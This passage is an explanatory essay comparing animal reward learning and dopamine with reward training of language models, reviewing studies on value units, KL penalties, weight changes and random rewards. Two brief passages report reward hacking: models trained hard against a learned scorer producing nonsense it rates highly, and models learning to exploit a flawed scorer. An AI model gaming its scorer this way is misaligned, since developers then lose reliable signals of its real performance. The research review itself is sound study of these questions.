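While the rat is learning that the tone leads to the click, there is no reward, so every reward prediction error is 0 and both sounds keep a value estimate of 0. But the rat's world model now includes a link from the tone to the click. Suppose the model gives the click a probability of 0.8 after the tone. When food later follows the click, the click's value estimate rises to 1, but the tone's stays at 0 because the tone isn't played at this stage. At the test, a rat that used only stored values would ignore the tone, whereas one that used the link would expect a value of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The tone has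 never come before anything that had value at the time, unlike the light in the juice example, which gained value by repeatedly coming before a tone that was already valuable.

The tone could also have gained its value earlier. If the click made the rat think of the tone, the arrival of food might have strengthened the thought of both. Dayan and Berridge cite evidence that learning can change the value of something absent. If an animal learns that a cue predicts a certain food and then gets ill after the cue alone, it can develop an aversion to the food. This explanation fits shard theory better, since reward would still strengthen whatever the animal was thinking about. But it depends on the predictive link just as much, because without that link the click would not make the rat think of the tone.

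The same thing happens with places. Byrnes describes an experiment from 1960 in which rats walked down a hallway to an empty box. Later, the experimenters put them directly into the box when it was full of food. The next time the rats were in the hallway, they ran.

In other experiments, animals learn that two things go together, and then their needs change. Dayan describes one in which rats drank salt water and sugar water, one with a bitter taste added and the other with a sour taste. The experimenters then made the rats crave salt for the first time and offered them the two tastes in plain water. The rats preferred the taste that had been mixed with salt. Robinson and Berridge cite an earlier experiment with a similar result for almond and banana flavours.

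A concept can therefore motivate an animal even if reward has never followed it. It can get its value through a predictive link to something else, and a change in the body can reverse that value without new learning. Sensory preconditioning, like the salt-craving rats, is a problem for a strict version of shard theory. But these results give little support to the idea that prediction creates values by itself, because each chain of predictions ends in food, salt or something else that an innate circuit can evaluate.

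A change in value does not always spread this easily. Dayan and Berridge report that when a reward loses its value, animals respond less to cues that came directly before it, but often keep responding to cues that only predicted those cues. According to *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995), how much rats reduce their lever pressing after eating the food while full depends on how long they have practised it. Pressing the lever may itself have acquired value, as with Byrnes's habit of taking out his phone.

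### How inferred values could train stored ones

An animal can thus use a stored value or work one out from its world model. Working out a value lets the animal adapt faster but takes more computation, so storing the results would be useful. In a model published in 2026, dopamine stores these results, which would explain a puzzling signal called a dopamine ramp.

When a rat or mouse runs towards a reward in a familiar place, dopamine in part of its striatum often rises steadily along the way. Ordinary temporal-difference learning predicts no such rise, because an animal that knows the route well should have no prediction errors left to correct. Some researchers concluded that dopamine represents value itself, which rises as the reward gets closer. But when experimenters suddenly moved mice forward in a virtual corridor, dopamine jumped briefly, and it jumped more after longer moves, as expected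 if dopamine tracks changes in value.

The model gives each place a stored value, which the animal learns slowly by temporal-difference learning, and an inferred value, which it works out from the reward at the goal and the distance to it. The error is

error = reward + (discount × combined value of the new place) − stored value of the old place

where the combined value is a mixture of the inferred and stored values. In the simulations the mixture was half and half, although a real brain might give more weight to whichever was more reliable.

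The reward and the discounted combined value together form the target that the stored value should move towards, so the target should be the best guess available, including anything the animal can infer. The last term is the prediction that the error corrects. This term should contain only the stored value, because only the stored value will change. If it also included the inferred value, an animal that had inferred the right answer would register little or no error, and its stored value would stay wrong.

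Suppose the reward is 1, the discount is 0.9 and all stored values are still 0. The animal moves from a place with an inferred value of 0.81 to one with an inferred value of 0.9. If only the target includes inferred values, the target is 0.9 × (½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0) = 0.405 and the prediction is 0, so the error is 0.405 and the first place's stored value starts to rise. In a symmetrical version, where the prediction also includes inferred values, the prediction would be ½ × 0.81 = 0.405 and the error would be 0. On the last step, when the reward arrives, the symmetrical version would have an error of 1 − ½ = 0.5, compared with 1 for ordinary temporal-difference learning. In the simulations, the symmetrical version learned more slowly than ordinary temporal-difference learning, and the model with inferred values only in the target learned fastest.

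The same arithmetic produces a ramp, because as the animal runs through places with inferred values of 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, the errors rise from 0.33 to 0.36, 0.41 and 0.45. Once the stored values are correct, the error between the two places in the example is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and the ramp disappears. Guru and colleagues reported in 2020 that ramps in mice fade with long training and return when the large and small rewards at the two ends of a track are swapped. Krausz and colleagues found in 2023 that getting a reward at a goal made the next ramp towards it steeper, even when the rat took a different route. A stored value for each place could not explain this, because the rat had not just been rewarded on the new route.

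People may also store values they have inferred. Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar (2022), in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, asked people to rate an irrelevant feature that had been on screen while they made a choice. The effect of rewards on the ratings depended on whether people should have made that choice, given how the task worked.

So far the 2026 model mainly explains existing results. It also assumes that the animal knows the distances to the goal, but doesn't explain how the animal learned them. The model does make testable predictions. The inferred values probably come from the frontal cortex, so silencing the path from there to the midbrain should abolish the ramps and slow the learning of stored values. Stimulating that path should produce a burst of dopamine activity without the delayed drop that follows stimulation of D1 neurons in the striatum,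 because inferred values enter only the target. However, this path can't account for every change in value that a need can cause, since rats with no neocortex still revalue a cue for salt.

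## Whether language models have counterparts to the brain's reward system

A rat can rush to a lever it used to avoid because its brain combines a learned expectation of salt with a signal that its body lacks salt. Findings like this can help predict what fine-tuning does to a language model only if the model has parts that do similar jobs.

| Part | In a brain | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
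| World model | Mostly the cortex, which learns by predicting its input | The whole network, which learns by predicting text |
| Source of reward | Innate circuits inside the animal | A scorer outside the model, present only during reward training |
| Value estimates | Connections from the cortex to the striatum | Possibly a small share of the network's units; some training methods add a separate network |
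| Error signal | Bursts and pauses of dopamine, from moment to moment | Often one number per answer, which the training software calculates |
| Bodily state | Hunger, thirst and other needs, which can reverse what a cue is worth | None, though instructions in the prompt can change what the model pursues |
| Learning during use | Connections change throughout life | Weights normally stay fixed, and the model adapts only within a prompt |

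Brains and language models are most alike in their world models, since both learn mainly by correcting their predictions. But a brain has partly separate structures for knowing, evaluating and acting, whereas a language model uses one set of weights for all three. When developers train a model to earn higher scores, they adjust the same weights that store its facts.

An animal's brain produces its own reward signals, whereas a language model's rewards come from an external scorer that developers disconnect when training ends. After that, nothing in a conversation, including a user's thanks, counts as a reward for the model unless developers later train on that conversation.

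A language model has no bodily supply that can run low, as salt can in a rat. An instruction in the prompt can immediately reverse what a model pursues without any new training, but a bodily need comes with an innate rule about what would satisfy it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. These might work a little like moods, but a concept of distress learned from text does not measure anything the model lacks.

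A language model whose weights are fixed during use can make the same mistake in every conversation. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that a learner that keeps updating soon corrects a bad value estimate, because reward arrives after it acts. Wrong estimates then matter mainly when an action is irreversible or when the learner deliberately never tries something, as when people avoid an addictive drug.

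### Scoring an answer against other answers

Many developers now use a method of reward training called group relative policy optimization, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer scores, for example, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training software then calculates

adjusted score = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

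and makes answers with a positive adjusted score more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose 2 of 8 answers are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58.

| Right answers out of 8 | Adjusted score of a right answer | Adjusted score of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
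| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

This resembles a reward prediction error because success counts for more when it is rare. If all 8 answers are right, the model learns nothing from them, just as dopamine neurons stop responding to juice that a monkey fully expects.

However, the model need not store any value estimate. The training software calculates the expected reward by averaging the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt, then discards the average. An animal cannot repeat exactly the same situation to get such an average, so it has to remember what usually happens.

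The timing also differs. A monkey's dopamine neurons respond to the light, before the juice arrives, whereas the software computes the adjusted score only after all the answers are finished. It then applies that score to every word of the answer, so if a right answer contains a mistake that the model later corrected, the words of the mistake also get +1.73.

Credit assignment therefore depends on averaging over many answers. Suppose both right answers and two of the wrong ones include a sign check. The check's scores add up to 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 ≈ +2.31. A careless shortcut that appears in one right answer and four wrong ones gets 1.73 − 4 × 0.58 ≈ −0.58. Over time the model becomes more likely to check signs and less likely to take the shortcut, much as the baby's grabbing outlasted its kicking.

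An older method, proximal policy optimization, is closer to the brain's reward system because it usually trains a second network to estimate, at each word, how much reward will follow. The finished chatbot does not need that network, so developers can discard it after training.

### Units that predict success

A model might still have learned value estimates of its own. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for these estimates in the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They call each position in the list a neuron, though "unit" is less misleading.

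The researchers had models answer questions whose answers could be checked. They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from one layer's units whether the finished answer would be right. They used temporal-difference learning, which trains the probe's estimate at each word to match its estimate at the next word, and its last estimate to match the actual result. After removing the units the probe relied on least, they found that fewer than 1% of units could predict success about as well as the full set. They call these units value neurons.

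Before the model has written anything, the predictions are only moderately good. Given one question that the model would get right and one that it would get wrong, the probe gave the first a higher estimate 67% of the time on average across four models and two sets of questions, where guessing would give 50%. The models' stated confidence ranked such pairs correctly 52% of the time, and question length did so 62% of the time. For the smallest model, question length beat the probe on both sets, so the units may partly reflect how hard a question looks. By the last word of an answer, the probe ranked pairs correctly more than 80% of the time in most cases.

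Xu and colleagues tested whether a model uses these units by setting the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time. They used a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen that had already gone through reward training. The intact model solved 75.2% of a set of maths problems.

| Units silenced (1% of one layer) | Average accuracy over four layers |
|---|---|
| Value units | 20.3% |
| Random units | 74.6% |
| Units that best predict the next word | 76.4% |
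| Units with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| Units chosen by Wanda, a method for finding important parts of a network | 65.8% |

Silencing value units did much more damage in some layers than in others, leaving accuracy anywhere from 37.0% down to 1.2%. The damage also depended on the task. In one layer, silencing them cut accuracy from 93.0% to 52.8% on easier maths problems and from 82.2% to 66.2% on science questions. Accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed less, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other.

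Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the units are specifically related to reward. General damage could produce a similar pattern, though, because reasoning takes many steps and recalling a fact takes few. If damage ruined 1% of steps, a 100-step solution would avoid errors only 37% of the time, compared with 99% for a one-step answer.

The researchers also looked for units that track errors. They divided answers into paragraphs and had the model finish each answer many times from the end of each paragraph. If the model succeeded in 25% of attempts that started just before a paragraph and 75% of those that started just after it, that paragraph had an error of about +0.5. A second probe learned to predict these errors, again from a small share of the units, which the researchers call dopamine neurons. In their examples, one such unit peaked when the model found a key step and dipped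 when it made a mistake.

The match was much looser on average than in these examples. Across the layers of one model, the rank correlation between predicted and actual errors averaged 0.28, even though the researchers counted only paragraphs with errors larger than 0.3. The signal still improved accuracy on maths problems. When the researchers had models write four versions of each paragraph and kept the one the probe rated highest, accuracy averaged 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when they chose at random.

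Reward training does not seem to create the value units. The Qwen model and its pretrained version share roughly 44% of their top 1% of units, compared with the 1% expected by chance. So predicting text may be enough to produce something like a value estimate.

Xu and colleagues describe the silencing experiments as preliminary. A probe trained on different answers might pick out different units. Some of the chosen units may also carry unusually large numbers, so silencing them would be disruptive whatever they represent. Silencing units chosen for such numbers did less harm, but the researchers still list this problem as unresolved. They did not study models with more than 32 billion parameters, or open-ended tasks with no clear measure of success. They call the biological names analogies, since a trained probe selected these units and nobody has identified them as a distinct type of cell.

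### Whether predicting success is the same as wanting it

A sports commentator can predict which team will win without caring about the result. In Byrnes's account of the brain, a value estimate both makes a forecast and keeps a plan active or suppresses it. The experiments by Xu and colleagues do not show that value units in language models also control plans this way. When the error probe helped choose between paragraphs, a separate program read the probe and made the choice.

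Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, tested something closer to wanting. They used conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and gets +1 or −1 each time. They compared the internal activity of the model Qwen3-8B before and after the point in a paragraph where the assistant satisfies a rule it has worked out. They call the direction of this difference the value axis.

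Activity along this axis was higher when the model described its answer to a maths problem as right. Raising it further made the model less likely to go back and correct itself, and lowering it made the model more likely to do so. The axis seems to work like confidence, at least in this model.

The researchers then trained 50 copies of the model to pick one particular word, such as "grapefruit", from short lists. Before this training, the preferred word scored highest on the axis 21% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Afterwards it did so 36.2% of the time. This looks like reward attaching value to a concept, but the researchers did not see the same increase when the word appeared in the user's list. Artificially raising the value of an option in that list also did not make the model choose it more often, which it probably would have done if the axis measured the model's preference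 for a word.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing rather than how desirable the word is. That confidence can affect unrelated work. Models that had to use their preferred word in variable names wrote shorter programs with fewer explanatory comments.

*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) describes a broader signal of good and bad. The researchers trained several models in a maze made of emoji with no obvious emotional meaning, rewarding them for reaching one emoji and punishing them for reaching another. They then extracted the pattern of activity associated with punishment and added it to the models during unrelated tasks. The models described themselves more negatively, expressed more doubt, refused more requests and kept going back over their work. The pattern had these effects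 even in models that had never been trained in the maze, so the maze training had used a signal that already existed.

The researchers interpret this signal as an estimate of how well things are going relative to the system's goals. If so, a model must already have goals, and the signal would not explain where they came from. One of the researchers suspects that the models did not come to like the rewarded emoji outside the maze, but the team did not study this rigorously.

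Most of the effects also appeared when the researchers replaced reward training with imitation fine-tuning. This fits the persona selection model better than it fits a strict reading of Byrnes's theory.

### Learning from reward within a prompt

Predicting text can also produce something like an error signal. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) had Meta's Llama 3 70B play a simple text game. In each of 30 rounds, the model chose left or right, saw an apple or an orange, then chose again and got points. Choices in the first seven rounds were random, and the prompt contained a record of the earlier rounds.

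The first choice never earned points directly, so a good player had to value it for the points it could lead to later. Llama often learned the best strategy, although its weights did not change. A simulated temporal-difference learner matched Llama's choices better than one that considered only immediate points. A smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama did no better than chance.

The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature's activity correlated with the simulated learner's errors at 0.58 and jumped when the researchers unexpectedly changed the rewards or the results of a choice. Silencing this one feature made Llama play worse.

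In a second task, Llama read a record of a simulated learner finding its way across a grid and predicted the learner's next moves. Llama predicted better when the record gave the true rewards than when the researchers replaced them with random ones, so it was using the rewards and not just copying a sequence. Demircan and colleagues found features whose activity correlated at 0.75 or higher with the simulated learner's errors. Silencing four of these features made Llama's predictions worse.

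The second task makes it hard to treat these features as Llama's own reward system. A monkey's dopamine neurons respond to juice that the monkey itself will get, whereas Llama's features tracked the outcomes of a learner described in the text. Text contains many descriptions of people and animals learning from success and failure, so tracking such errors helps a model predict text well. When the prompt describes the model as the player, the model may use the same features to predict what a player would do.

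Of everything in the table, these features also come closest to learning during use, but the model loses what it learns this way once the prompt is gone. Temporal-difference learning can also teach a system which events tend to follow which, so a third task involved no rewards. Some neuroscientists think dopamine helps rats learn such sequences, so this kind of error signal may not be specific to reward in either rats or language models.

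### Byrnes's argument that language models differ in kind

Byrnes thinks the analogy between brains and language models fails before reward training begins. During pretraining, a model learns that the next letter in a document is "a". When someone later uses the model to write, it produces an "a" in the same context. Pretraining has turned an observation into an action without a separate system evaluating whether to write "a".

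A brain cannot turn predictions into actions as directly as a language model can. Someone who watches a friend reach for a cup predicts sights and sounds, but to reach for it themselves, they have to send commands to their muscles. According to *Foom & Doom 2*, there is no straightforward way to translate those predictions into muscle commands. People do imitate each other, but Byrnes thinks they do so because they want to, and that this desire comes from reward. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone they admire does it, and may avoid it if someone they despise does.

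Byrnes gives the example of watching a man called Ahmed wait in a queue and then get ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns that the queue leads to ice cream, but will join it only if they already want some. By contrast, a language model that learns to predict what people like Ahmed write also learns to write that way, and Byrnes thinks the model also acquires human-like desires and habits as a result.

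If this is right, reward plays different roles in the two systems. A brain has to use reward to build skilled behaviour from scratch. A pretrained model can already behave in many skilled ways, and training on people's ratings makes some of them more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. Without it, Byrnes says, training hard against a learned scorer tends to produce nonsense that the scorer rates highly. A brain can learn from reward much more aggressively and still become more capable.

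Byrnes estimates that when a current model does something skilful, 99% of the explanation is that a person would have done it in a similar situation. He illustrates this with made-up chances of writing a difficult proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on ratings and 30% after training on automatically checked answers. Pretraining accounts for 47 of the about 49.5 powers of ten gained, or 95%. But the later training raises the chance from 0.1% to 30%, so pretraining's share depends heavily on how one counts.

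### Imitation and culture in people

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 2*, a reader questioned whether human imitation always depends on reward. The reader suggested that infants may learn that hidden objects still exist by absorbing a cultural assumption, and might absorb kindness in the same way. Byrnes answered that baby chicks behave as if hidden objects still exist even if they have never met another animal. He also argued that kindness cannot be an unspoken assumption, because people everywhere know they can choose whether to be kind. The reader mostly accepted this, but still wondered whether early imitation might shape people's social drives.

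The evidence from earlier in this debate is mixed. Dopamine seems to guide young songbirds as they copy an adult's song, which supports Byrnes. Children worked harder for plastic discs after seeing other children receive them, which is better evidence for the reader's view, unless they only wanted to be like the other children.

A more direct reply is active inference, a theory on which the brain moves an arm by predicting sensations such as the feeling of a hand around a glass. If so, the brain acts out some of its predictions. But these predictions are about the person's own body. Someone who expects a stranger to raise an arm does not usually raise their own, so much of the contrast remains even under this theory.

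Byrnes's argument explains well how the two systems differ at the start. A model that begins reward training can already write as people with all sorts of goals, whereas a newborn has innate drives and little idea of how to satisfy them. But the argument does not show that reward works differently once training is under way. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Byrnes that developers could move gradually from language models to systems that learn mostly from reward, and that many safety techniques would carry over. Byrnes expects the difference between the two systems to shrink if developers use much more reward training, because less of a model's behaviour would come from imitating people.

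## How much reward training changes a pretrained model

Byrnes's expectation about heavier reward training depends on whether reward builds something new in a pretrained model or only makes some of its existing behaviour more common. Most of the evidence comes from maths problems, which are easy to score automatically, so it is more informative about abilities than about values.

### How much a score can teach

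A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss. It carries less when the result is predictable. If a model passes 1% of the time, each score carries about 0.08 bits on average. If the model never passes, the scores carry no information.

In pretraining, the model learns from every token (a word or word fragment). Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that when answers are thousands of tokens long, a model learns roughly a thousand times less information per token from reward training than from imitation. Thinking Machines trained models on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 answers to each, so the scores carried at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reward training, learned from 5.3 million scored answers, and those scores would fit in less than a megabyte.

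If reward training supplies so little information, a small change to the model should be enough to store it. The researchers tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The smallest add-on for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters. Training only this add-on with reward worked as well on maths as training all the weights.

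The one-bit limit applies to policy-gradient methods. A system that also learned to predict the results of its actions could learn much more from each attempt. A small amount of information can have a large effect. For example, one bit is enough to determine which language a bilingual model uses.

### Reweighting what the model already does

When developers penalize a model for straying from its pretrained version, they usually measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of log(new probability ÷ old probability). It is 0 when the two models agree exactly. Training then tries to maximize

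average reward − (penalty weight × divergence)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, discuss what a perfect optimizer would produce:

new probability = old probability × e^(reward ÷ penalty weight) ÷ constant

The constant again makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Call the probabilities given by this formula the target. Rearranging the formula gives

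reward = penalty weight × [log(target ÷ old probability) + log(constant)]

If we substitute this for the reward in the quantity that training maximizes, the old probabilities cancel, which leaves

penalty weight × [log(constant) − divergence of the new model from the target]

The constant does not depend on the model, and a divergence is never below 0, so the best possible model matches the target exactly.

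Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question, and the penalty weight is 0.5. A reward of 1 then multiplies an answer's probability by e², or about 7.39, before rescaling.

| Answer | Old probability | Reward | Before rescaling | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.240 |
| Right, by the usual method | 0.299 | 1 | 2.209 | 0.757 |
| Right, by an unusual method | 0.001 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

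The two right answers keep their old ratio of 299 to 1. Reward made both more likely, but pretraining still determines which method the model uses. Reducing the penalty weight to 0.1 almost eliminates the wrong answer, but the unusual method still gets only 0.3%. It can become the more likely one only if it earns a higher reward than the usual one. With a reward of 2 and a penalty weight of 0.1, its probability would rise to 99%. An answer whose probability starts at exactly 0 stays at 0 whatever its reward.

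The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the starting belief and the reward as evidence. This fits the persona selection model, in which training examples are evidence about the Assistant's character. However, the formula applies to whole answers and has no term for characters. It also doesn't determine how the model will answer prompts that weren't in training.

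### Where real training departs from the formula

Many researchers now leave out the penalty, as Miahi and Belilovsky do in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026). Without it, a model gets the highest possible average reward by giving only top-scoring answers. Korbak and colleagues point out that even with a perfect scorer, training would then favour a model that repeats a single best text, if there is one. Earlier researchers had seen models lose fluency and variety in this way when trained to translate, summarize or write stories. In practice the penalty may matter less than this suggests, since *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that it often makes little difference compared with stopping training early.

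Ordinary training steps can also favour common answers more than the formula does. For example, a very simple model might have one adjustable number for each of the three answers and convert these numbers into probabilities with a softmax. One policy-gradient step with a learning rate of 1 raises the number for the usual method by 0.209 but the number for the unusual method by only 0.0007, because the model produces the unusual answer so rarely. The usual method goes from being 299 times as likely as the unusual one to about 368 times as likely.

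A real model also has to produce an answer before a scorer can reward it. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question when training R1-Zero. At that rate, an answer with a one-in-a-thousand probability would turn up for about one question in 63, and a one-in-a-billion answer almost never would. The same limit applies to bad behaviour. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a model too weak to find a flaw in its scorer by chance can't learn to exploit it.

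### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares published models before and after reward training. Reward training left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged (86% in R1-Zero), while imitation fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. The researchers then repeated the reward training on two models, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models were nearly identical to those trained without this restriction and did at least as well on every test.

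Many of the weights counted as unchanged in these figures had probably received changes too small to register, so reward may leave less of a model alone than the figures suggest. Developers usually run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that cannot represent a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight. For a weight of 0.05, the smallest change it can represent is about 0.0002. A typical step of reward training moves a weight by about 0.000003, so the weight would have to move in the same direction for around 65 steps before the change registered.

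Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights received a training signal at each step, but about 99% looked unchanged in bfloat16 afterwards. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) similarly found that more than 99.4% of weights changed at each step in the high-precision copy that the training software keeps. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models in a 32-bit format instead, and found that no weights stayed unchanged and performance was identical.

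In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) agree that rounding exaggerates the effect but argue that it can't fully explain it. Small changes add up in the high-precision copy, so a weight that kept moving in one direction would eventually show a change. Using a measure designed for bfloat16, they found 36–92% of weights unchanged after reward training and 0.6–19% after imitation. They also compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and methods. In one part of the network, the changed weights overlapped by about 58%, compared with about 43% expected by chance, so the starting model affects where the visible changes occur.

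The smallest shares of weights left unchanged by reward training, 36% and 38%, came from two versions of a model that had trained for unusually long, over 3,000 steps in one case. Longer training may therefore change more of the network, but a count of changed weights can't show whether the model has learned anything new.

### Training 13 numbers

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested how small a useful change can be. The researchers froze a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained 13 added numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Each number adjusts many weights at once, in proportions the researchers fixed beforehand. Reward training raised accuracy on a set of school maths problems from 76% to 91%, while imitation raised it to only 83%.

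They also trained the model on harder problems and averaged its accuracy over six maths tests:

| Numbers trained | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion weights | 55.2% |

Training thirteen numbers thus gave about two-thirds of the gain from training every weight. So few numbers could not have stored many new facts or methods. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and mainly had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. In the second set of experiments, which used different test conditions, the model scored 88.2% on the school problems before reward training, instead of 76%, so some of the gain in the first set may have come from learning to answer in the expected way.

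Reward training may suit small changes to a model because averaging over many scored answers mostly cancels out the effect of irrelevant wording. A single example answer doesn't separate the key step from the author's choice of words, so a model trained on it has to learn both.

The result has limits. The model had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers to do equally well, and smaller models also needed more. Morris and colleagues tested only maths, and Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining.

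### Why reward training forgets less

A model's answers are a more direct measure of change than its weights. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and software tool use. They used either imitation or a right-or-wrong reward with no penalty for diverging from the original model. They then tested abilities the training had not targeted, such as programming and general knowledge. Reward training left those abilities almost intact, whereas imitation often damaged them while reaching similar performance on the new task.

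To find out why, they took a small network that could already recognize digits and clothes and trained it to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a right answer for a picture of an even digit. Training by imitation pushed the network towards one arbitrary set of right answers, while training with reward let it keep the right answers it was already most likely to give. The further its answers on the digit task moved from the original ones, the more it forgot about clothes. This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models.

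How much a model changes seems to depend mainly on whether the training answers resemble its own, rather than on reward itself. When the researchers chose correct example answers that were as close as possible to the network's original ones, imitation caused even less forgetting than reward training. In another experiment, models that imitated their own correct answers behaved much like those with ordinary reward training. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that imitating a model's own correct answers left 69–91% of its weights unchanged.

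Shenfeld and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, reward training with no penalty converges on the perfect solution closest to the starting model. In the three-answer example, that solution would eliminate the wrong answer and keep the 299-to-1 ratio. They proved this for training that repeatedly reweights the model's answers and fits the model to the result, so a real network taking small steps may not reach that solution. The researchers did not test the largest models.

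### Gains from random rewards

If reward mostly brings out what a model can already do, even a bad reward might help. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen maths model with several kinds of reward and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| For correct answers | 29.1 |
| For particular incorrect answers | 24.1 |
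| At random | 21.4 |
| For putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues noticed that the model often wrote Python code while reasoning, although it couldn't run it. Code appeared in 65% of its answers before training and in about 90% or more afterwards, even when the rewards were random. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it.

But that habit can't explain the whole gain. If answers with code and answers without it had each stayed as accurate as before, raising the share with code from 65% to 90% would have lifted overall accuracy from about 49% to 58%. Even using code every time would have added only about 11.5 points. The model must also have become more accurate when it used code, when it didn't, or both.

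A random score doesn't indicate which answer is better, so the increases and decreases it causes in an answer's probability should roughly cancel. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from training on random scores to a cap that the training software puts on each change in probability. Suppose the cap is 20%. A word with a probability of 0.9 reaches the cap if it falls to 0.72, but it can never reach the cap by rising, because a 20% rise would take it past 1. The cap therefore limits decreases more than increases, and words that were already likely become more likely. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that this bias is too small to account for the gains.

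The model may have remembered the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the pretraining text included test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of them, whereas a Llama model could complete 3.8%. On newly generated calculations, random rewards brought no meaningful improvement, and only correct rewards produced stable gains. Shao and colleagues' own results are consistent with this explanation. On a 2025 competition that none of the models could have seen in pretraining, the weaker rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage. Random and incorrect rewards also mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

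Memorized answers may not explain everything. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The outcome depended strongly on whether a maths instruction accompanied the strings. A prompt can apparently bring out useful behaviour, which random updates then sometimes reinforce. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the cause of the original gains is unsettled. The content of reward still matters, because correct rewards worked better on unfamiliar problems.

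### When selection produces something new

Shao and colleagues connect their results with a hypothesis that Yue and others also put forward in 2025. The hypothesis is that reward training, at least at the scale of open research, brings out abilities the pretrained model already has rather than teaching it new ones.

Researchers can test whether later training added a new ability by giving the pretrained model many attempts at the same task. In Byrnes's made-up example, later training raised the chance of writing a difficult proof from 0.1% to 30%. This could look like a new ability to a user who asked each model only once. But the pretrained model would have had a 63% chance of writing the proof at least once in 1,000 attempts, so the later training made an existing ability more reliable.

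Longer tasks make the distinction less clear. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the pretrained model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If reward training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model will complete the task 36% of the time. The pretrained model could already do each step, but it completed the task so rarely that nobody would have found a success by sampling.

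Repeated training can extend this process, because each round makes some answers more common, and variations on those answers then appear often enough for the scorer to reward them. The baby in shard theory's juice example progressed in a similar way. Selection cannot add to a fixed set of answers, but the set a model is likely to produce changes during training. Short experiments that find only existing abilities therefore don't show that much longer training would add no new ones.

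### Whether leading models still learn mostly by prediction

How much reward training changes a pretrained model depends on what we count. Thinking Machines estimates that leading models are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens, and text typically has about one bit of unpredictable content per token. Even 10 trillion tokens would then contain about 10 trillion bits, almost two million times as much information as the scores that trained R1-Zero. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, provides a rough check on the pretraining figure by estimating that GPT-4's weights have about 3 bits of storage for each token of training text.

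This conclusion would hold even if developers used much more computation for reward training. Suppose they used 10 trillion tokens, as many as for pretraining, and each answer was 10,000 tokens long. Reward training would then use at least half of the total computation, because the model has to write the answers as well as learn from them. But there would be only a billion answers, so the rewards would provide at most a billion bits, a ten-thousandth of the pretraining total.

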